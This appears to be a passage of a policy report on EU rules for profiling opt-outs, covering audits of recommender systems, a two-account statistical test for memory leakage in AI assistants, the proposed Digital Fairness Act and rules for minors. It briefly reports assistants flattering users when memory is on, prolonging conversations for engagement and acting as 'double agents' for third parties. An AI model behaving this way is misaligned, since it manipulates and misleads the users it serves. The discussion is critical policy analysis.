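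Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that the fine closed only one of four lines of investigation and left the one on recommender systems open. The European Commission's next finding against Temu, in November 2026, again concerned illegal products. In the Shein case, the Commission's list of enforcement steps, as updated on 6 November, showed nothing after the opening.

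The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, complained in July that the Commission was enforcing the duties on systemic risk while leaving Article 38 "effectively dormant". The AliExpress commitments are an exception, but the complaint is otherwise hard to dispute. Even when the Commission criticised TikTok's personalised feed in November for drawing people into "rabbit holes", it relied on the duties to assess and reduce risks.

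The Temu case offers a precedent for testing. An independent organisation bought chargers and baby toys on Temu for the Commission, which used the results as evidence. Testers could check a recommender system in much the same way by opening accounts, browsing for a few weeks, switching profiling off and recording what they see.

### What the platforms' auditors tested

Auditors have looked at more services than the Commission has, though not always very deeply. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four reports from the first round of DSA audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. Two accounting firms did these audits: EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

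At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the user's options. It concluded that the options influenced the main parameters of the recommender system, but did not report by how much. At Facebook and Instagram, EY reported that a control was available and "directly and easily accessible". Its reports on the two apps were nearly identical, although the apps differ. A Dutch judge later found that Facebook's control was not directly and easily accessible, though the app may have changed in the meantime.

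These tests concerned the control that Article 27 requires. On Article 38, Solarova and colleagues conclude that auditors can confirm an alternative exists, but not that it eliminates profiling. The alternative might use less data and target people by other means.

The YouTube test would miss this because it compares one user before and after a change. Suppose a cooking fan switches profiling off and the number of cooking videos falls from 90 in 200 to 40 in 200. If a new user would see only 17, many of the remaining cooking videos may still come from the fan's profile. To find out, the auditor would have to compare people with different histories after they had all switched profiling off.

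KPMG was more candid about TikTok, writing that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems, and so could not determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Four reports by two firms are too few to establish a pattern, but a platform that chooses and pays its own auditor has little reason to prefer one that admits such gaps.

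The auditors followed a general standard for assurance work whose methods, such as inspecting documents, interviewing staff and repeating procedures, come from financial auditing. These methods suit an accounting control, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today, but a recommender system keeps changing as it learns from new data and as the company modifies it. The EU's audit rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but do not specify how much is enough.

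Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe better tests, and later rounds may have improved. Even so, the public cannot learn from the published versions whether a user's old profile still affects the feed after they switch profiling off.

### Testing from outside with controlled accounts

Researchers can test a feed without the platform's help by creating accounts and having software operate them. They make the accounts differ in one respect, such as viewing history, and compare what the platform shows each one. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test how well people can get rid of a topic on TikTok.

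The researchers improved the method by cloning accounts. Their software recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, then sent the same data from new accounts. They tested this on an account that had watched cooking videos, comparing four clones with the original and with three accounts that had no history. The clones' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's, and much more than the feeds of the accounts with no history. The researchers could then treat each clone differently and see how its feed changed.

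The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. In each run, an account first showed interest in the topic by searching for it and watching 25 videos. It then went through 200 videos in its main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Over the next 200 videos, some clones of the account skipped the topic and others marked it "Not Interested". Half of each group then started watching the topic again, while the rest continued as before.

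| Result | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos on the topic out of 200, account that showed interest | 89 | 76 | 89 |
| Videos on the topic out of 200, account that skipped everything | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs in which "Not Interested" removed more than skipping did | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Runs in which the topic returned after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

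In a separate test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. So the control works, at least for an account that uses it on every cooking video. But TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, where many people may never find it.

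An AI model, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, classified videos as on or off the topic using their descriptions and hashtags. Its labels matched the majority view of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time. It missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true numbers for cooking are probably higher.

Kaplan and colleagues call the return of a topic a "relapse", which suggests that TikTok kept information about the old interest, but their experiment does not show this. A new account that watched cooking videos would also begin to see more of them, as the first stage demonstrated. To test whether TikTok kept the information, the researchers would have to compare an account returning to cooking videos with a new account that started watching them on the same day. If the returning account's feed filled with cooking videos faster, TikTok had probably kept some information about the earlier interest.

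"Not Interested" also differs from the non-profiled option because it adds information to the profile instead of setting the profile aside. But cloned accounts could test the non-profiled option too. A researcher could switch profiling off for both a clone with a cooking history and an account without one, then count the cooking videos each receives. If profiling has stopped, the counts should differ only by chance. Solarova and colleagues also recommend using simulated users to check whether the non-profiled option changes anything.

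Such results can go out of date quickly. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months repeating earlier tests of TikTok and found that the importance of different signals had changed. Their conclusions also depended on which measure they used. They ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically to measure how much two feeds differ by chance. They also requested the accounts' data under the GDPR and found that TikTok may have ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows. If a platform never builds a profile of a test account, switching profiling off will appear to work. A tester must therefore show that the account's history affects its feed before testing the switch.

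### Why an assistant is harder to check

A tester can count the cooking videos in a feed, but an assistant's answers are harder to compare. The model usually chooses each word partly at random from several likely ones, so two accounts with no history can get different weekend plans. If one plan includes a swim and the other a hill walk, that difference alone doesn't show that the assistant is personalising its answers. The tester needs many answers, and someone has to judge whether the differences match the users' histories.

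An assistant may also keep a memory without using it. If someone asks about photosynthesis, a note about their knee will probably have no effect on the answer, whether or not the switch works. The tester therefore has to choose questions that the history could plausibly affect. Asking the assistant whether it remembers anything is unreliable, because the model may not have access to what the company has stored. Explanations from feeds have been unreliable too. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

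A user's history can remain in summaries and connected accounts as well as in saved notes. If an answer mentions the knee, the tester has to work out which of these that detail came from. The tester should disconnect other accounts first, then reconnect them one at a time to see which ones the switch doesn't cover.

A provider cannot undo pooled training for one user, and comparing two accounts would not reveal the training's influence, because both use the same trained model. The test below therefore covers only how the assistant uses information about the individual user.

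### A test with two accounts

Suppose a tester opens two accounts with the same assistant, on the same plan and in the same city. For several weeks, the tester uses one account to chat about vegetarian cooking, a sore knee and a tight budget, and the other to chat about steak, mountain running and expensive hotels. The tester then switches personalisation off in both and sends them the same 200 prompts, such as "plan my weekend" or "recommend a birthday treat". The tester enters each prompt in a new chat, at the same time in both accounts.

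A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads a description of each history. For every prompt, the judge sees the two answers in random order and guesses which history produced which answer. Identifying one answer also identifies the other, so each pair counts as one guess, for a total of 200. If the histories don't affect the answers, the judge should be right about half the time.

Luck will move the score a little above or below 50%. For n guesses, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), or about 3.5 percentage points when n is 200. By luck alone, the score will be more than 1.96 standard deviations away from 50% only about 5% of the time. The upper limit is therefore:

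0.5 + 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.57

A score above about 57%, or at least 115 correct guesses, shows leakage at the 5% level. If the switch works, the test will wrongly report a problem at most about once in 20 attempts. The 5% includes very low scores as well as very high ones, because a judge who was wrong 115 times would also have found a real difference between the accounts, but misunderstood it.

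The test can also miss a leak. If the judge's true success rate is 60%, the score will reach 115 about four times in five. To see what 60% means, suppose that a share f of the answers gives the history away and the judge can only guess at the rest. The expected score is then:

f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.5 + f / 2

A rate of 60% therefore means one answer in five reveals the history, and 55% means one in ten. The next table shows the chance of detecting leaks of different sizes.

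| Prompts | Correct guesses needed | One answer in ten leaks | One in five leaks | Two in five leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 8% | 24% | 78% |
| 200 | 115 | 26% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 800 | 429 | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An assistant that leaks in one answer out of ten would pass the 200-prompt test about three times in four. Many users would consider that leak rate a serious failure, so a regulator might prefer 800 prompts. This should not be a great burden if software sends the prompts and a model judges the answers. People should check some of the model's guesses, much as the TikTok researchers compared their classifier with human raters.

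The tester should first run the test with personalisation on. If the judge then scores 90%, a score of 52% with personalisation off is good evidence that the switch has a large effect. If the judge scores only 55% with it on, the prompts may be too dull or the assistant may never have stored the histories, so a pass with it off would be very weak evidence that the switch works.

Two accounts are also too few. Companies often try a new version of a product on some of their users, and one account might get a version that writes longer answers. A judge who expected mountain runners to like detail could then score well even though nothing had leaked. Using many pairs of accounts, with the histories assigned at random, would reduce this problem. The tester should also check that the result does not depend on one or two pairs.

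The tester can detect some leaks without statistics by mentioning an invented detail in an early chat, such as a boat called Marmalade Duchess. If the assistant mentions the boat in a new chat with personalisation off, it must have used the history. But an assistant could stop mentioning such details and still recommend cheaper restaurants to the user with the tight budget, so the test needs the judge as well.

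### What a pass would leave open

An assistant can pass the test and still leak. If the judge gets 104 of 200 right, the score is 52%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 59%. At 59%, nearly one answer in five would reveal the history. Rare leaks can also be the most harmful. An assistant that used old chats only in the five prompts about health would raise the expected score to just 51.25%, and would almost certainly pass. A tester who is worried about leaks in health answers should run a separate test on health questions.

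The judge looks for differences between the two accounts, so it would miss any effect they share. For example, memory profiles made some models more likely to agree with users in general, and a hidden profile could make the assistant flatter both users equally. Adding accounts with no history would help, because the judge could then try to tell them apart from accounts with one.

The test also cannot show whether the company has deleted a memory or just stopped using it. A tester could mention the boat while personalisation is off, switch it back on a month later and ask about boats. If the assistant gives the boat's name, the company kept the conversation and used it again. If it does not, the company may still have a copy. Requesting the account's data under the GDPR, as Mosnar and colleagues did with TikTok, might reveal stored notes and summaries, but only if the company's reply is complete.

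Failing the test would not prove that the company had broken the law. The assistant might have followed an instruction the user had saved, which involves no profiling. Testers should leave such instructions out of the histories or test them separately. Otherwise, a company could fail because its switch left saved instructions in place, as a good switch should.

### What an auditor would need from the provider

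An auditor with access to the company's systems could check directly much of what an outsider has to infer. The most useful record would be the assembled prompt. With personalisation off, the prompts for the two test accounts should be identical except for details such as the time. If one of them contained the note about the knee, the auditor would know that the switch had failed to keep it out, even if the answer never mentioned it.

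| What the provider would supply | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The assembled prompt for each test answer, including hidden instructions and search results | Whether notes, summaries or old chats reached the model |
| The wording of any web searches | Whether personal details influenced what the assistant looked for |
| A list of every place that holds information about users, with the setting that controls it | Whether the switch misses any of them |
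| Logs of when the system read, added or deleted memories | Whether it kept building a profile while personalisation was off |
| Any scores or lists of numbers learned about individual users, and a record of their use | Whether the system chose between finished answers according to a user's tastes |
| The model version and a way to run the same prompt again | Whether a difference came from personal information or from chance |
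| Records of which chats the company used for training | Whether it respected training opt-outs |
| A dated list of changes to the model, memory and settings | Whether the result applied to the whole year |

The auditor needs the records of individual scores as well as the prompt log, because a company could use a learned score to choose between answers the model has already written. The list of changes would address the problem KPMG had at TikTok, where it lacked evidence about how the system had changed during the year.

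An auditor who could rerun prompts could test whether a particular detail in them changed the answers. If a note about a tight budget had slipped into a prompt, the auditor could run the prompt 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If cheap restaurants appeared in 80 answers with the note and 30 without it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. An outsider can't run this test, because only the company can remove a single line from the assembled prompt.

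A company could reasonably object that these logs would threaten privacy. People who switch memory off do not want a new archive of everything they type, and even an auditor should not read their conversations. The auditor could use test accounts instead, but a company that could identify them could treat them more carefully than other accounts.

The company could keep all assembled prompts for two days, with strict limits on access. The auditor would open accounts without telling the company, run the test and then ask for those accounts' logs before they expired. This need not involve storing data longer than companies already do, since OpenAI may store even temporary chats for up to 30 days. For all other accounts, software could count the prompts that contained remembered information even though the user had switched personalisation off. The count should be zero, and the auditor could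 check that the counter works by adding a memory to a test prompt.

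## Opt-out, opt-in or duties on the provider

Most people may never touch a control, even one that is easy to find, keeps their setting and really stops profiling, so the law has to settle what happens to them. Article 38 is an opt-out rule, because it lets personalisation run until the user turns it off. Under an opt-in, personalisation stays off until the user turns it on. A law can also put duties on the provider that apply whatever the user chooses, such as forbidding a video app to fill a depressed teenager's feed with videos about self-harm.

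### The case for and against each design

An opt-out lets the many people who enjoy personalised services have them from the start, while everyone else can switch personalisation off. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, used this argument in November 2026 to defend off switches for addictive features. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports her example of "streaks", the counters in sports and language apps that show how many days in a row someone has practised. Streaks may keep people in an app longer than they intended, but many adults like them. However, an opt-out protects only people who know about it and get round to using it.

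Under an opt-in, personalisation stays off unless the user agrees to it. The company then has to explain it well enough for people to agree, whereas under an opt-out it benefits from keeping the unpersonalised version hard to find. But a company can also get consent by pestering people, as many websites do with cookie banners. And people who would have liked personalisation may never find out that it exists.

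Duties on providers protect people who never open the settings, and can address harms that no user could notice alone. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and from the gap in power and information between companies and users. If they are right, adding a setting does not remove the cause. However, duties require a regulator to decide, often on disputed evidence, which designs are bad for adults who may enjoy them.

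### Why a majority does not settle the default

One way to choose a default is to pick the setting most people would prefer. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users of an assistant keep the setting they are given, and that 56 of these 80 would prefer memory if they thought about it. Turning memory on by default gives 24 people something they don't want, while leaving it off deprives 56 of something they would like, so "on" seems better by this measure.

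The two mistakes may not be equally bad, however. Let h be the harm to each person who gets unwanted memory, and b the benefit that each of the others misses. "Off" is the better default when:

24h > 56b

This is true when h is more than about 2.3 times b. In general, if a share q of the people who keep the default would prefer personalisation, "off" is better when (1 − q)h > qb. The number of people who keep the default affects how much the decision matters, but not which default is better.

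In a video feed, the harm h may be a few wasted evenings. With an assistant, it could be a colleague seeing an answer on the screen that was influenced by a note about a miscarriage. The benefit b may also be larger with an assistant, because memory can save people a lot of retyping. Nobody seems to have measured h or b.

A company could also make everyone choose. If h is 3 and b is 1, people lose 72 units in total with memory on by default and 56 with it off. Asking the 80 people leads to a smaller loss than either default if they understand the question and answering it bothers each of them by less than 0.7 units. One such question is probably worth the trouble, but cookie banners became so unpopular because every website asked the same question.

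### The advice that the DSA's drafters did not take

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU's institutions on data protection, wanted profiling in feeds to be opt-in. In February 2021, two months after the Commission's draft of the DSA, it strongly recommended making the version without profiling the default in its Opinion 1/2021. It relied on the GDPR's principle of data protection by default, under which a company may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose unless the person decides otherwise.

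How strongly the principle supports the advice depends on how one describes the platform's purpose. A platform can show people posts in date order without a profile, but it needs one to show each person the posts they will like. Companies write their own statements of purpose, so a legislator who wanted profiling off by default would have been wise to put that default in the DSA itself.

The legislators did not require an opt-in, so each provider decides which version users see first. An opt-in would have changed what hundreds of millions of people saw on the day the rule took effect. It might also have been harder to defend in court. When the General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to Article 38, it relied partly on the fact that customers could go on using profiled recommendations as before. Under an opt-in, customers would have had to request those recommendations.

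### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission revived the argument over defaults on 11 November, when it proposed its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the new rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases.

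Dolejš points out in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would cover every business that targets consumers in the EU, whatever its size. It would therefore apply to Claude as well as ChatGPT, and to the small video app that Article 38 does not cover.

Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can lead to compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions". Ströbele Romero adds misleading push notifications. According to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网), the AI provision in the leaked draft concerned systems that simulate a personal relationship to encourage people to keep interacting. Adults would get a way to switch such features off. The Commission could later add other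 features by delegated act, without a new law.

None of these accounts lists memory or profiling among the features. In early 2025 the Commission's options included letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations, which is closer to Article 38, according to a passage published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user every evening that it missed them and asks about their dog. Article 17 would apparently let the user turn off the simulated affection. That might change how the chatbot uses its note about the dog, but the note could remain and still affect how it plans the user's weekend. An off switch for addictive features would therefore be a poor substitute for a personalisation switch. The Commission could perhaps add memory to the list of such features, but it would have to show that memory itself leads to excessive use, which is doubtful for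 someone who only wants vegetarian recipes.

Other parts of the proposal may do more for people who refuse memory. Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces for all traders, closing a gap in Article 25 of the DSA, which binds only online platforms. A new blacklist would prohibit repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An assistant that asked every week whether the user wanted memory back would run a considerable risk of breaching that ban. Article 29 would forbid any design that undermines the new duties, so a company that provided a switch under Article 17 could not make it hard to find.

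The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind that consumer law protects. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) regard this as a useful clarification of existing law. The clarification matters for free assistants because a company that manipulated someone into another hour of chat could break consumer law even though the user bought nothing.

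The DSA bans online platforms from showing profiled adverts to minors and from showing anyone profiled adverts that use sensitive data. Article 12 would extend both bans beyond online platforms. If an assistant's profile of a user included a bad knee, the company could not use that detail to show them adverts for knee braces.

To sell a loan, an assistant could probably use a note that the user is short of money, since debt is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, and that Article 12 leaves this out. The gap is serious for assistants. Goutbeek (2026), a researcher at the European Policy Centre, cites survey data showing that a significant share of Europeans who use ChatGPT rely on it for emotional support or relationship advice.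 Loneliness is not sensitive data either, unless it amounts to information about health.

### Why the Commission chose an off switch

The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience.

The second concern is reasonable, since some people would never find the setting and would miss features they like. The first is weaker. If people want a feature, many will turn it on, and a business model that fails when they have to opt in may have depended on their not thinking about it. But inertia would also hold back people who would have liked the feature.

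The public consultation gave the critics some support. Among respondents who favoured EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted people to opt in to such features. In the same consultation, 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. People who answer consultations tend to care about the subject more than most, and the 58% also leaves out everyone who opposed EU action. It therefore does not measure how many Europeans want an opt-in, and the question did not concern an opt-in for memory.

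EDRi had asked for more in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), which proposed that features that encourage people to spend time or money be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, thinks the Commission's version leaves people to protect themselves from techniques that companies design and test on them. She also worries that a company accused of manipulation might defend itself by pointing out that an off switch exists. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, also wants the features off by default.

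Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens, predicted a new "stupid cookie banner" on every app and said that technology companies had wanted an opt-out all along. The comparison is awkward for her side because cookie consent is legally an opt-in. People came to hate the banners because nearly every site showed one, often with a refusal button that was hard to find. They could come to hate an opt-in for addictive features too, unless the law also limits how often companies may ask. Asking once per account and keeping the answer would avoid most of the problem with either an opt-in or an opt-out.

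Some consumer groups were disappointed, but according to Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, Agustin Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation called the proposal a "much-needed tool".

Industry replies that the act goes too far. ITIF (2026), an American think tank on technology policy, called addictive design a "made-up category" and said that the Commission had cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It argued that a rule against "excessive" use could apply to a good novel. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but it matters less for an off switch than for a ban, because people can have good reasons to stop autoplay without being ill.

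Companies also argued that the EU already had enough rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, wanted stronger enforcement of existing law, noting that the GDPR and the DSA already regulate personalised advertising. Apple, Google and TikTok argued much the same, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The Dutch case against Meta partly supports them, because a court found that the existing DSA required a lasting choice of feed. But the court could rely on Article 38 only because Meta's apps are very large.

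According to East Money, the Commission expects the proposal to bring benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time that people would otherwise lose, and compliance costs of €678 million a year. This comparison depends heavily on the value assigned to an hour of unwanted scrolling. The German government was unconvinced before the proposal appeared and preferred to amend the existing directives.

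### Agents and a choice without a default

For AI agents that conclude contracts, the proposal uses neither an opt-in nor an opt-out. Dolejš explains that under Articles 26 and 27 a consumer would have to make an active choice, at first use, among three levels of autonomy:

- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
- The agent asks only for certain kinds of contract, according to criteria the user sets, such as a maximum price.
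- The agent concludes contracts without asking.

The user could change the level at any time, and the provider would have to confirm the choice in a form the user can keep. The rules would cover an agent even if its user approves every purchase.

These levels limit what an agent may buy but don't limit what it may remember. A user could insist on confirming every purchase while the agent used months of their emails to decide which hotels to propose. The second level is still relevant to personalisation, because a maximum price is a declared preference. An agent told to spend at most €90 a night has less need to infer a budget from the user's bank statements.

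The method also suits memory. A new user could choose between an assistant that remembers nothing, one that keeps only what the user asks it to keep, and one that decides for itself what to save. People answer this question more thoughtfully when they understand what is at stake, which is hard before the first conversation, so the assistant could wait to ask until the user first mentions something worth keeping. It should keep nothing beyond that chat until the user has answered, and not ask again after a refusal.

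Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the impact assessment cites, considers the agent rules the most innovative part of the proposal. An information duty is meant to stop agents from becoming "double agents", which appear to work for the user while also serving someone else. A shopping agent with a detailed memory could be a very effective double agent, since its memory would contain what the user can afford and which arguments usually persuade them. Asking the user to choose the agent's level of autonomy would not prevent this.

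### Duties at work: TikTok and Meta

The DSA's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, in Articles 34 and 35, already apply whatever the user chooses. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached them. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling, which keeps "rewarding" people with new videos, could put them into "autopilot mode". The finding also concerned TikTok's autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system.

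TikTok already had screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and wanted changes to the basic design, including the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to contest them.

The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July. According to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026), the Commission wanted Meta to disable both features, and Meta risked a fine of up to $12 billion. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can still answer, so neither case shows that the Commission's view of the law will prevail.

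A platform could comply fully with Article 38 and still lose such a case, because the risk falls mostly on people who stay with the profiled feed. It could also make that feed quite safe and still breach Article 38 by offering no alternative. The Commission needs evidence of a serious risk to enforce the duty to reduce risk. A user can refuse profiling for any reason or none, and someone who dislikes being profiled gains little from a safer feed.

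A duty on the provider could deal with flattery by assistants better than a switch can. Memory made several models more likely to agree with users who were in the wrong, and a person who enjoys the agreement has no reason to turn memory off. Once Articles 34 and 35 bind ChatGPT, OpenAI could compare the assistant's answers with and without memory as part of its risk assessment and correct the difference for everyone. It is less clear whether flattery is a systemic risk under the DSA. That would be easiest to argue for users in a mental health crisis, since the act expressly covers serious harm to mental well-being.

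### Minors

The arguments for letting people choose are weaker for children, who may not understand what a profile is and are unlikely to read the settings. EU rules for minors therefore rely much more on defaults and bans.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the duty to protect minors under Article 28 of the DSA recommend turning off autoplay, streaks and push notifications by default. They also advise platforms to give more weight to the preferences children declare than to those inferred from their behaviour. If a 13-year-old selected "football" but paused over a video about dieting, the platform would give more weight to the football selection. But Article 28 covers only online platforms, so it may not apply to ChatGPT as a search engine.

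The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would go further. Ströbele Romero writes that it would ban addictive features for children, and Kitson reports plans to keep children under 13 off social media. The Act's age limits and safety requirements would also apply to AI chatbots, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

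CFG's response to the Digital Fairness Act consultation recommended that personalisation based on a child's emotions be off by default, with children able to opt in. That seems too permissive for a companion chatbot, because lonely children are the most likely to opt in.

Any special rule for minors requires the company to know who is a minor. EDRi objects that such rules lead to age checks in more places and would rather ban harmful practices for everyone. An assistant could estimate age from the way someone writes, but that would mean profiling every user to protect some of them from profiling. The Digital Fairness Act partly avoids this by not obliging traders to process extra data to find out who is a minor. As a result, a company can keep showing profiled adverts to a child whose age it does not know.

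A default that protects everyone needs no age check. If memory stayed off until the user turned it on, a 12-year-old who lied about their age would at least start without a profile. The child could still turn memory on, so the default would not be enough to prevent the most harmful uses.

### Rules outside the EU

China has had a broader opt-out since March 2022. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation require providers to offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. The duty does not depend on the number of users, whereas Article 38 has a threshold of 45 million. Providers must also let users select or delete the tags about them that the system uses for recommendations, which Article 38 does not require.

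Deleting a single tag suits people who want a better profile rather than none. But a right to edit a profile apparently does not ensure that people use it, since many of the Chinese users whom Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed still steered their feeds indirectly. For an assistant, the equivalent is deleting one saved memory. This is easier to understand than deleting a tag, but it does not work for a preference stored as a list of numbers.

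In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 against "addictive feeds" for people under 18. A platform needs a parent's consent before it may order a minor's feed using information associated with the minor or their device. This is an opt-in by the parent. The laws exempt some things the user has asked for, such as posts from a particular account, so platforms can still show minors a feed of the accounts they follow without that consent. An industry group challenged California's law as a restriction on free speech, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025.

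Both American laws define these feeds in terms of media that users generate or share. A paragraph that an assistant writes for a teenager would fall outside that definition, even if the assistant tailored every sentence to a detailed profile. To cover assistants, the laws would have to describe them separately, much as the EU's drafters did by naming simulated relationships.

| Rule | People it protects | What happens if they choose nothing |
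|---|---|---|
| Article 38 DSA | Users of the largest services in the EU | The provider decides, and usually profiles them |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Adults using any consumer service | Addictive features stay on |
| Digital Fairness Act, agent rules (proposed) | Consumers whose agents conclude contracts | They must choose a level before first use |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Children | The ban on addictive features applies |
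| China's recommendation rules | Users of recommendation services | Personalisation can stay on |
| New York and California laws | People under 18 | No feed based on their data unless a parent agrees |

### Which design suits which use of memory

An assistant's memory can have different defaults for different uses. It can help with the user's task, for example by letting the assistant leave almonds out of a cake recipe for someone with a nut allergy. It can also help the company choose adverts or keep the user talking. People who welcome the first use have not necessarily agreed to the second.

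| What the assistant does | Design that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction the user saved | On | The user has already chosen it |
| Saves facts from chats for later tasks | Active choice at first use | Both possible mistakes are costly, and one question can avoid them |
| Infers tastes or traits to improve answers | Opt-in | The user never stated them and may not know about them |
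| Uses memory to select adverts | Opt-in, with a ban for health, debt and distress | The benefit goes mainly to the company and the advertiser |
| Uses memory to prolong conversations | Duty on the provider | The people most affected are the least likely to switch it off |

The second row is the most debatable. A company could argue for an opt-out because memory is far more useful after a month of chats than on the day someone turns it on. That argument is much weaker if the assistant can make memories from old chats, as ChatGPT may, because someone who agrees in June can then still have it remember what they said in May. The company should ask users whether to include old chats, since they may have spoken more freely when memory was off. Under an opt-out, someone who starts in May and turns memory off in June has already had a month of answers based on it, and may have made decisions because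 of them.

The table also depends on telling the uses apart, which is difficult when they rely on the same note. "How is your knee today?" could lead to better exercise advice or be a way to restart a conversation that had ended. A tutor that remembers which verbs a student gets wrong and suggests practising them tomorrow is both improving its teaching and prompting another conversation, which the student may welcome.

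The company's own experiments would help to separate personalisation that serves the user's task from personalisation that serves engagement. If users finish a weekend plan in six messages without memory and in four with it, memory is serving the task. If a new version also asks personal questions and the average rises to eleven messages, with no more plans finished and no better ratings from independent judges, the extra seven probably serve engagement. An auditor could ask which of these numbers the company used when it decided to release the feature. A longer conversation does not prove manipulation, because some people like to chat, but a company that measured only length would have no evidence to rule manipulation out.

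Advertising gives companies a motive to blur the distinction. Goutbeek argues that adverts bring to AI the incentives that made social media worse, and that users and regulators find the risks much harder to detect in AI. Subscriptions weaken this motive but do not remove it, because companies also want subscribers to renew, and people find it hard to cancel an assistant they confide in. A duty that applied only to assistants with adverts would therefore miss some of the risk.
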